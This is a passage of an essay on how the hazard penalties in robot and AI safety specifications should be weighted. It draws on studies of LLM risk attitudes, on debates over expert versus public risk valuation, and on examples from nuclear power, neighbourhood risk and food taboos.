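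*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* measures risk attitudes through behavior rather than personality questionnaires. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, sorted patients by urgency and invested money. They rated the danger of each situation from 0 to 100 before acting, so the study could compare how boldly they behaved at the same level of perceived risk. Five of the models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

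Leaving out the exception after seeing the results looks suspicious, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for the consistency. Five models ranked at random would fall in the same order in all three tasks once in 14,400 times, and being free to drop any one of six models raises the chance to at most 1 in 2,400. Response bias is a more serious worry. A model that habitually gives high danger ratings will seem bold because it acts normally in situations it has rated as very dangerous. All three tasks use the same kind of rating, so the model would seem equally bold in each, and the consistency could come partly from how models use the scale.

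*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) provides the best evidence that some measured attitudes carry over to realistic work. The researchers studied 54 models and 547 people. They collected dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to pay for training in a new career, and had another model compare how risky the models' advice was. Surveys such as DOSPERT predicted which models would give riskier advice, but choices between lotteries didn't. This is another reason not to infer much about safety rules from GPT-4o's imitation of gamblers in Hong Kong and Nanjing.

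Fish and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Meyer and colleagues. Most of Meyer and colleagues' models were small open ones, while Fish and colleagues tested models from six large developers and excluded any that answered too erratically. Capable models may well have a general level of caution that questionnaires can detect. But general caution affects how strict a specification is overall, and tripling every penalty leaves the implied premiums unchanged. Even a questionnaire that measured general caution perfectly would not measure how a model weights fires against trips.

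The implied premium needs a separate safeguard against response bias. Dividing one penalty by another cancels out a model's general tendency to write large numbers, but not a tendency to give the larger number to whichever hazard sounds more important. To correct for this, the auditor can adapt Meyer and colleagues' reversed items by asking for penalties in half of the prompts and, in the other half, for the number of events that the specification should allow. A model that sets the penalty for a fire 2,000 times as high as the penalty for a trip should allow 2,000 trips for every fire. If it allows only 50, the best single estimate of the ratio is the geometric mean of 2,000 and 50, or about 316, and the premium on fires falls from 10 to about 1.6.

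The auditor should also check that the model's answers are consistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models to price flights, apartments and hotels one at a time, then state what price change would make a user indifferent between two of them. The two sets of answers persistently disagreed. For hazards, the auditor could ask how many times worse a fire is than a trip, a trip than a chemical spill, and a spill than a fire. Those three ratios should multiply to 1. If they multiply to 5, no single set of severity scores can match all the answers, and the extra weight on fires will depend on which question she asked.

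## When expert estimates should prevail and when public weightings should

Suppose an auditor finds that a model's penalties for the warehouse robot put an implied premium of 10 on battery fires. The engineer could remove the premium so that the penalties follow the experts' estimates of harm, ask the warehouse workers how much extra weight fires deserve, or leave the numbers alone. Measurement can't settle which of these is right. American lawyers, philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about the same choice in regulating pollution and nuclear power, and most of their arguments apply to robots too.

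### The argument for experts

The argument for following expert estimates has three premises:

1. A safety specification exists to reduce harm.
2. Experts predict harm better than the public does.
3. Resources are limited, so any weighting that departs from predicted harm lets more harm happen.

The best-known defenders of relying on expert estimates are the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and Stephen Breyer, who joined the US Supreme Court in 1994. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1995, first published in 1993), Breyer proposes an independent agency with enough prestige and authority to regulate health risks coherently. Zubler (1994), in a review with the same title, retells some of Breyer's examples. A federal rule on aircraft cabin fires cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion per life. Sewage disposal regulations were meant to save one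 life every five years, but by encouraging incineration they would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year, or ten for every life saved.

Breyer puts part of the blame on the public. In a 1990 comparison by the US Environmental Protection Agency, the public gave high priority to industrial pollution of waterways and little to radon, and the agency's experts did the reverse. Congress responds to the public's fears with strict and inconsistent laws. The laws work badly, which makes the public more fearful. Breyer would break this circle with a small group of civil servants who have worked in several agencies and don't face the usual political pressures.

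Sunstein's book *Risk and Reason* (2002) argues for subjecting every safety rule to a cost-benefit test. According to Shrader-Frechette's 2003 review, also titled *Risk and Reason*, he compares rules by their cost per life saved and argues that expensive ones can kill people by making a country poorer, since poorer people die younger. Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher, objects that Sunstein offers no experiments or statistics to show that regulation typically has this effect. Sunstein also thinks that relying on experts respects the public's wishes. Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* explains his argument that people would disown fears that come from faulty reasoning, so experts who ignore those fears give people what they would want if they thought clearly.

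### How far the arithmetic goes

Breyer's figures support the premise about limited resources less strongly than they seem to. Moving 4.2 billion dollars from hazardous waste to cabin fires wouldn't save 42,000 lives, because cabin fires kill far fewer people than that. The relevant figure is the cost of saving the next life. Zubler quotes Christopher DeMuth, an official in the Reagan administration, on rules that remove 95% of a risk when removing 90% would cost half as much. The last five percentage points then cost as much as the first 90, or 18 times as much per point. The money for those last five points would probably do more good elsewhere.

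However, it has to be possible to shift risk from one hazard to another. If the warehouse robot has a single risk budget for fires and trips, the engineer can lower the penalty for a fire and raise the penalty for a trip, and the robot will cause a few more fires but many fewer trips. If each hazard has its own budget, relaxing the limit on fires leads to more fires, and perhaps faster deliveries, but not fewer trips.

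The premise also assumes that every unit of harm is equally bad, which a defender of cost-benefit analysis doesn't have to accept. Zubler argues that economics doesn't put a single price on all lives, because people demand different compensation for different kinds and amounts of risk. He reads Breyer as objecting that the gaps between rules are too large for any economic explanation. By that standard, a premium of 2 on fires might be acceptable, but one of 42,000 wouldn't be.

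### What goes into an expert estimate

Experts' claim to predict harm is strongest where accidents are common and recorded. For cases without frequency data, Shrader-Frechette cites work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which found that experts make the same mistakes about probability as lay people, even after a warning. She adds that risk analyses are typically wrong by 4 to 6 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000 to a million). The International Atomic Energy Agency found an uncertainty of 8 to 12 orders of magnitude in the US Department of Energy's estimates of radiation doses for the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

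Shrader-Frechette takes this to mean that the doses could be up to a trillion times higher than the department said. But a range that wide doesn't make its top end likely, and a lay guess about the doses would be no more reliable than the official one. The uncertainty is a better argument against precise weights. If experts can't say within a factor of 10,000 how much harm a hazard does, nobody can tell whether a model's premium of 10 on that hazard departs from expert opinion.

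Expert estimates also contain value choices. Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, describes how the analyst Inhaber compared energy technologies by the workdays lost to accidents and illness. He counted a day lost to cancer the same as a day lost to a sprained ankle. He also treated 1,000 separate fatal falls from roofs as equal to one nuclear accident that kills 1,000 workers. Some of these choices may be defensible, but an engineer who copied his totals into a specification as the harm $h$ would adopt all of them without knowing it.

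The standard of proof is also a value choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that scientists generally guard more carefully against false alarms than against missed effects, which is a good policy for deciding what goes into a textbook. But if studies of a new solvent give some reason for concern without proving harm, and the engineer therefore enters its harm as zero, the specification favours the people who want to use the solvent over those who have to breathe it.

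### Consent, fairness and what a rule expresses

The remaining premise is that a specification exists to reduce harm, and some of Sunstein's critics think this leaves out things that matter in themselves. By Sunstein's figures, industrial toxins in the environment kill 60,000 Americans a year. He considers it irrational that the public demands spending on them but not on programmes to encourage exercise and a better diet. Shrader-Frechette replies that people generally have a right to decide how much they exercise, whereas a factory has no right to impose its waste on the neighbours just because lack of exercise is more dangerous. She also asks whether a risk is fair and whether its victims can claim compensation. She still wants experts involved, calls cost-benefit analysis necessary but not sufficient, and complains that Sunstein wrongly portrays her as an opponent of it.

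In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of another of Sunstein's books, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argue that many fears he treats as errors express people's ideas of a good society. They say expert cost-benefit analysis removes those ideas from the law along with the mistakes. Kahan gives the example of nuclear waste. Some people object to leaving the problem to future generations because of what that would express about our values, and estimating the chance that those generations will solve it doesn't answer the objection. After Sunstein replied, Kahan and Slovic (2006) maintained in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing such views as faulty reasoning.

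Sunstein's account implies that emotion is a substitute for thinking. If it is, feelings should influence opinions less among people who know more. Kahan and four colleagues ran an experiment on opinions about nanotechnology. Some 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet almost 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings predicted those opinions more strongly among people who already knew something about nanotechnology, and also among people who received information before they answered. The result fits Kahan's view that people need information before they can tell how a technology relates to their values. It also fits the explanation that people use new information to justify what they already felt. Kahan says the study isn't conclusive.

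### The argument for public weightings

In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, Kahan (2005) grants that experts may know more about the size of a risk, but denies that they have special competence to say which values the law should express. An accident database can show how many people burned and how many fell, but not how much worse it is to burn than to fall. The people who face the risk seem to have the best claim to make that judgement.

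However, their weighting may rest on a factual error. Shrader-Frechette recounts that during the First World War, the US Navy removed doorknobs from a number of battleships because it thought they spread syphilis. Venereal disease deserved serious concern. As late as 1910, about a quarter of all blind Americans had lost their sight to a venereal infection at birth. But the Navy overestimated the probability of catching syphilis from a doorknob. Giving people the best available probabilities before asking for their weights should remove some of these errors, at least among those who believe the figures.

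Prejudice is harder to correct with figures. Kahan discusses patients who fear catching HIV from an infected surgeon but accept many larger risks of surgery. People with a hierarchical worldview worry more about catching HIV than individualists do, and Kahan suggests that the fear expresses condemnation of groups they associate with AIDS. Such a patient could know the exact probability and still want a heavy penalty. Kahan doesn't think the law should follow every public weighting, because some are unjust even if they aren't irrational. He also offers a defence of Sunstein's position that Sunstein didn't use, which is that the dry language of costs and benefits may stop cultural groups from using safety rules to attack one another. Kahan says he is "very uncertain and ambivalent" about whether this is a good enough reason to adopt that language.

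Workers surveyed in the week after a fire may give fires far more weight than they would a year later, but a specification may stay in use for years. Surveying them twice, several months apart, would show how much of that weight lasts. The later answer isn't necessarily better, because people forget as well as calm down.

Zubler objects to any single weighting, whether from experts or the public. People who take the same medicine have different aims and attitudes to risk, so he would rather give them the information and let them decide. This is a good argument about drug labels, but it helps less with a warehouse robot, which has to follow one set of penalties around everybody.

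### Would people pay more to avoid a dreaded death?

If people value preventing some deaths more than others, they should be willing to pay more to prevent them. Governments do spend unevenly. Friedman notes in *Priorities for Preventive Action* that the US government spends over 100 billion dollars a year fighting terrorism, which kills about as many Americans as lightning and accidents with home appliances. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at 11.6 million dollars, so by that figure the spending would have to prevent about 8,600 deaths a year to pay for itself. If it prevents 1,000, each prevented death costs 100 million dollars, nearly nine times the department's figure.

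That ratio could be a dread premium, but it could easily have other causes. Counterterrorism also protects property and political stability, and the officials who set the budget aren't spending their own money. Dread seems unlikely to explain some other gaps in spending. Shrader-Frechette reports that American safety rules once implied spending 30,000 dollars to save a car passenger and 5 million, about 167 times as much, to save a steelworker.

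Breyer's examples don't fit the idea of a dread premium very well either. Passengers in a burning aircraft cabin have almost no control over an accident that could kill them all, but the cabin fire rule was the cheap one. Cost per life saved mostly depends on how expensive the remedy is. An agency that saves lives for $100,000 each might have been willing to pay a hundred times as much.

The experiment on the word "nuclear" comes closer to measuring a premium. The word put people off nuclear power even when they could see the death figures. But the result is a share of the electricity supply, which can't be converted into a price per death.

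Some risk assessors have proposed counting $n$ deaths in a single accident as $n^2$ deaths, because large accidents disrupt society. Shrader-Frechette mentions this formula without endorsing it. Suppose one technology kills 100 people a year in separate accidents, and another kills 10,000 people at once every hundred years. Both kill 100 people a year on average, but under the formula the separate accidents count as 100 deaths a year and the disasters as $10{,}000^2/100$, or a million. Under a specification that used the formula, preventing one death in such a disaster would justify allowing 10,000 deaths in separate accidents. Many people give disasters extra weight, but surely few would give them that much.

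The engineer could ask the warehouse workers how many deaths from falls a programme would have to prevent to be as worthwhile as one that prevents ten deaths from fire. An answer of 20 implies a premium of 2 on fires. The engineer should specify that the victims in both cases are the same age and suffer for the same length of time, or the answer will include differences that already belong in $h$. None of the spending figures replaces this survey or justifies a premium of 10 on fires.

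### The model's default

A language model's own weighting appears to have the weakest claim of all, because the model has limited expertise and no mandate. Models rated car faults badly, though they came close to experts when they had evidence and a precise question. But even a model that could predict every injury perfectly would have no authority to decide how much worse a burn is than a broken hip.

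Every specification needs some weighting. Zubler says of laws and regulations that any rule affecting safety places a value on lives, even if only implicitly. It therefore makes little sense to object to a model merely for supplying a default.

It makes more sense to object to a default that nobody notices. An engineer with odd views about fire risk affects one warehouse, but a popular model could apply the same weighting to thousands, and each engineer might take it for ordinary practice.

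A reasonable default would make costs proportional to expert-estimated harm, which implies a premium of 1. This isn't neutral, since it favors the view that all injuries of the same severity are equally bad. But an outsider can reproduce it from accident records, and anyone who wants a different premium can say what it should be and why. The model could also note in a comment next to the costs that nobody has yet approved a premium for any hazard.

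### Nuclear power and cars

In the cost formula $c = p \times h \times v$, experts can supply the probability $p$ and the physical harm $h$, and the people affected can supply $v$, the value they place on avoiding that harm. This works well enough for fires and trips. If experts find that a fire does 200 times as much harm as a trip, and workers want each unit of harm from a fire to count twice as much, the cost assigned to a fire should be 400 times the cost assigned to a trip.

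Nuclear power is a harder case. Some risk assessors call people inconsistent if they travel by car but oppose nuclear power, because they accept a large risk and reject a smaller one. Whether values alone could justify this depends on how much the two risks differ. In the 1970s, cars killed about 50,000 Americans a year. The official worst case for a reactor was 3,300 prompt deaths with a yearly probability of 1 in 2,000,000, or 0.00165 expected deaths a year. For that accident to weigh as much as all the car deaths, a reactor death would have to count as 30 million times as bad as a road death.

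The experts disagreed about the harm, though. According to Shrader-Frechette, the US government concluded that a catastrophic core melt could kill 145,000 people. At the same probability, that makes 0.0725 expected deaths a year, and the required ratio falls to about 700,000, which is still larger than any plausible difference in values.

An error in the probability could matter much more. If the official probability was too low by a factor of a million, the upper end of what Shrader-Frechette calls typical, the larger accident would cause 72,500 expected deaths a year, more than cars. But it would happen every two years on average, and decades of American reactor operation rule that out. If the probability was too low by a factor of 10,000, the accident would cause 725 expected deaths a year and happen about once in 200 years, which the operating record can't rule out. A ratio of about 70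 would then be enough, which is still high but much easier to imagine.

So most of this dispute is over questions for experts, and they can't settle it. Asking the public only for $v$ would also be misleading, because someone who distrusts the official probability can compensate by giving a very large $v$.

Some objections to nuclear power don't belong in any of the three numbers. Shrader-Frechette notes that American law in 1990 limited reactor operators' liability to $7.2 billion, while a Soviet estimate put the losses from Chernobyl at $283 to $358 billion. Victims of a similar accident could have recovered less than 3% of their losses. Changing the liability law would help compensate them, while a higher safety cost might make such an accident less likely but wouldn't compensate anybody.

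### A hazard with almost no data

Suppose the warehouse switches to a new kind of battery that might release toxic gas. Experts think a release would do as much harm as a fire, 200 units, but can only say that one will happen between 0.01 and 10 times per million hours. The expected harm is then between 2 and 2,000 units per million hours. Trips cause 200, so the gas may do anywhere from a hundredth as much harm as trips to ten times as much.

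Experts can't supply a single $p$ here without also deciding which mistake would be worse. Choosing 10 protects the workers if the battery turns out to be dangerous, while 0.01 protects the company from needless precautions. Shrader-Frechette argues that in cases of doubt there are scientific, ethical and legal reasons to protect the public before the producer. Instead of the usual rule of maximising the average outcome, she prefers maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

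Maximin is a poor guide if every option has a terrible worst case. The old batteries can burn the warehouse down, so refusing the new ones isn't safe either. The rule also doesn't account for how likely each outcome is, so the choice would stay the same even if we learned that a gas release is a thousand times less likely than anyone thought.

The precautionary principle in European law is more flexible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, governments may, and often should, act against a danger that scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect but can't yet prove. The principle doesn't specify how strongly they should act.

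For hazards like this one, the division of labour should change so that experts report the whole range and workers help decide how cautious to be within it. The specification should also state when somebody will review the number. Before air bags came into wide use around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women, but the bags still caused many injuries, most of them minor. Engineers then used records of real accidents to make those injuries rarer and less severe. A cautious $p$ for the new battery makes sense at first, but after five years without a leak it may rest only on an outdated guess.

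### A risk imposed on one neighbourhood

A company could spread its delivery robots across a city of 100,000 people and expect one injury a year. Or it could send them all through one neighbourhood of 1,000 people and expect 0.8. The second plan causes less harm in total, but a resident there faces a yearly risk of 1 in 1,250 instead of 1 in 100,000, 80 times as high.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example. One plan exposes a single person to a 0.9 probability of death, and another exposes each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1 respectively, so a rule that minimises expected deaths requires the first plan. Many people would find that unfair to the single person.

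A different $v$ is the wrong way to correct this. If injuries in the neighbourhood counted for more than 1.25 times as much as injuries elsewhere, the company would spread its robots out. But the residents' injuries aren't worse than other people's. The trouble is that the same people bear all the risk, and the specification can deal with that through a separate budget for each neighbourhood $g$:

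$$J_{C,g}(\pi) \le d_g \quad \text{for every } g$$

Each budget also has to cover risks from other sources. Shrader-Frechette retells a story by the philosopher Jonathan Glover about 100 bandits who each steal one bean from each of 100 bowls. No bandit does noticeable harm to anyone, but all the villagers are left without lunch. A neighbourhood with a robot route, a waste plant and a motorway may be in the same position, even if each source meets its own limit. City-wide averages can hide this, as in Shrader-Frechette's example of Black Americans, who live in areas with dirtier air than white Americans do.

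Somebody still has to decide who counts as affected. If only the residents count, every neighbourhood may refuse. In one American survey that Shrader-Frechette cites, 10 to 12% of people would willingly live within a mile of a nuclear plant or hazardous waste facility. If the whole city votes, 99,000 people can outvote the 1,000 on the route. Van de Poel (2025) treats how to weigh the interests and rights of different parts of the population as a moral uncertainty, separate from uncertainty about the facts, so expert estimates can't remove it.

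Even a community's agreement to a risk may not settle the matter. According to Shrader-Frechette, the towns most likely to accept a dangerous factory are those that most need the jobs and know least about the danger. Appalachian coal miners had a similar problem, because absentee companies controlled 80% of the land and mineral rights, along with the only jobs. The neighbourhood might accept the robots to get a new clinic, but its consent would be worth more if it could have got a clinic some other way.

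### A local food taboo

A kitchen robot might work in a town where most people refuse to eat a certain kind of meat. If food scientists find the meat perfectly safe, $p \times h$ is zero. The division of labour lets the residents choose $v$, but their choice has no effect because the safety cost is zero whatever value they pick.

How the specification should handle the meat taboo depends on the reason for it. If residents believe that the meat causes fever, they are making a factual claim that experts can test. If they believe that eating it is wrong, medical evidence is irrelevant, and serving it to them without their knowledge would wrong them even if nobody fell ill. The specification should therefore include a separate rule, such as "never serve this meat to anyone who hasn't asked for it". A language model that listed this rule under food poisoning would mislead the health inspector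 and probably annoy the residents.

The taboo also shouldn't bind people who don't share it. Shrader-Frechette mentions the Hima, who believe that cattle die if women go near them. A rule that kept women away from cattle would restrict the women, some of whom might not agree with it, to prevent a harm that doesn't exist. The kitchen robot's rule withholds only a dish the residents don't want, and it lets a visitor order the meat.

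### Ways to authorise a weighting

When an American agency proposes a rule, it normally invites public comments before deciding. Anyone can point out a missing hazard or a doubtful figure. But commenters are self-selected, companies can pay staff to comment, and the agency doesn't count comments as votes. Public comment can give a weighting some authority only if the draft states it. The Department of Transportation's plan to produce drafts in 20 minutes makes it easy to forget to include the weighting.

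Senator Joseph Biden called Breyer "presumptuous and elitist" for wanting to insulate regulators from politics. Breyer's answer, which Zubler quotes, is that a central group would turn many separate decisions into a few policy choices and publish its criteria, so Congress and the public could see what the government was doing. The same approach would suit model-written rules. An agency could publish a single table of values for different kinds of death and injury, invite comments on it, and require every draft to use it, so that people could debate the values in one place instead of across hundreds of preambles.

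Companies and research groups have asked people about the principles that guide language models. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss language model of that name, describes a Swiss AI Charter that another model uses to judge answers during training. The developers asked 163 Swiss residents, recruited through the research platform Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich, whether they agreed with each principle. Agreement was high for every principle, and the developers concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values. They plan to invite other institutions and communities to help refine it.

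This is reasonable evidence that the charter doesn't offend many people, though volunteers from Prolific and a university laboratory may not resemble the rest of the country. It is much weaker evidence about weights. A person can agree with the charter's principle of handling trade-offs openly and have no idea which side of a trade-off should win. Nearly everyone would also agree that a robot should avoid fires and avoid tripping people, so a survey has to make people choose between the two to authorise a weighting.

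People tend to agree more easily on a list of hazards than on how to weigh those hazards against each other. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) had members of the public contribute statements for a language model's constitution, and left out statements that had little support or that divided the participants' opinion groups. One omitted statement would have put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another would have put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Leaving out both avoids imposing either view on the people who reject it, but the model still has to do something when individual liberty and collective welfare conflict.

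A survey should also distinguish what people want for themselves from what they want for everyone. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) showed 51 people two constitutions and asked which they preferred personally and which they preferred for governing AI across the United States. It asked another 50 people similar questions about individual principles. A warehouse worker who doesn't mind a risk to herself may not want to impose it on her colleagues, so an engineer should ask her both questions and use the second answer for a robot that works around everyone.

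Whichever procedure the engineer uses, the draft should list probability, harm and value separately. With invented figures for the warehouse robot, it might look like this:

| | Passing close to a person | Passing close to a battery | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that an accident follows | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | Safety engineers, from simulations |
| Harm if it does | 1 | 200 | Safety engineers, from accident records |
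| Value per unit of harm | 1 | 2.5 | Warehouse workers, by survey |
| Safety cost | 0.05 | 0.5 | The product of the three |

If new tests show that only 1 close pass in 10,000 starts a fire, the penalty for passing a battery falls to 0.05 without another survey of the workers. The engineers also don't need to repeat the simulations if the workers change their minds about fires. Limits for particular groups, bans, and rules such as the one about the meat should go below the table, with the name of whoever asked for them.

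Shrader-Frechette recommends a similar approach for public policy, cost-benefit analysis with explicit ethical weights. She would also rank experts by how accurate their past predictions were, which would help the engineer decide whose probabilities to use. The table can't prevent every abuse. Workers who distrust the simulations can ask for a higher value to compensate, so the survey should include a question about whether they believe the probabilities. A language model can also fill in all twelve cells in a few seconds, including those that record who supplied the numbers, so somebody should check that the survey took place before the robot goes to work.
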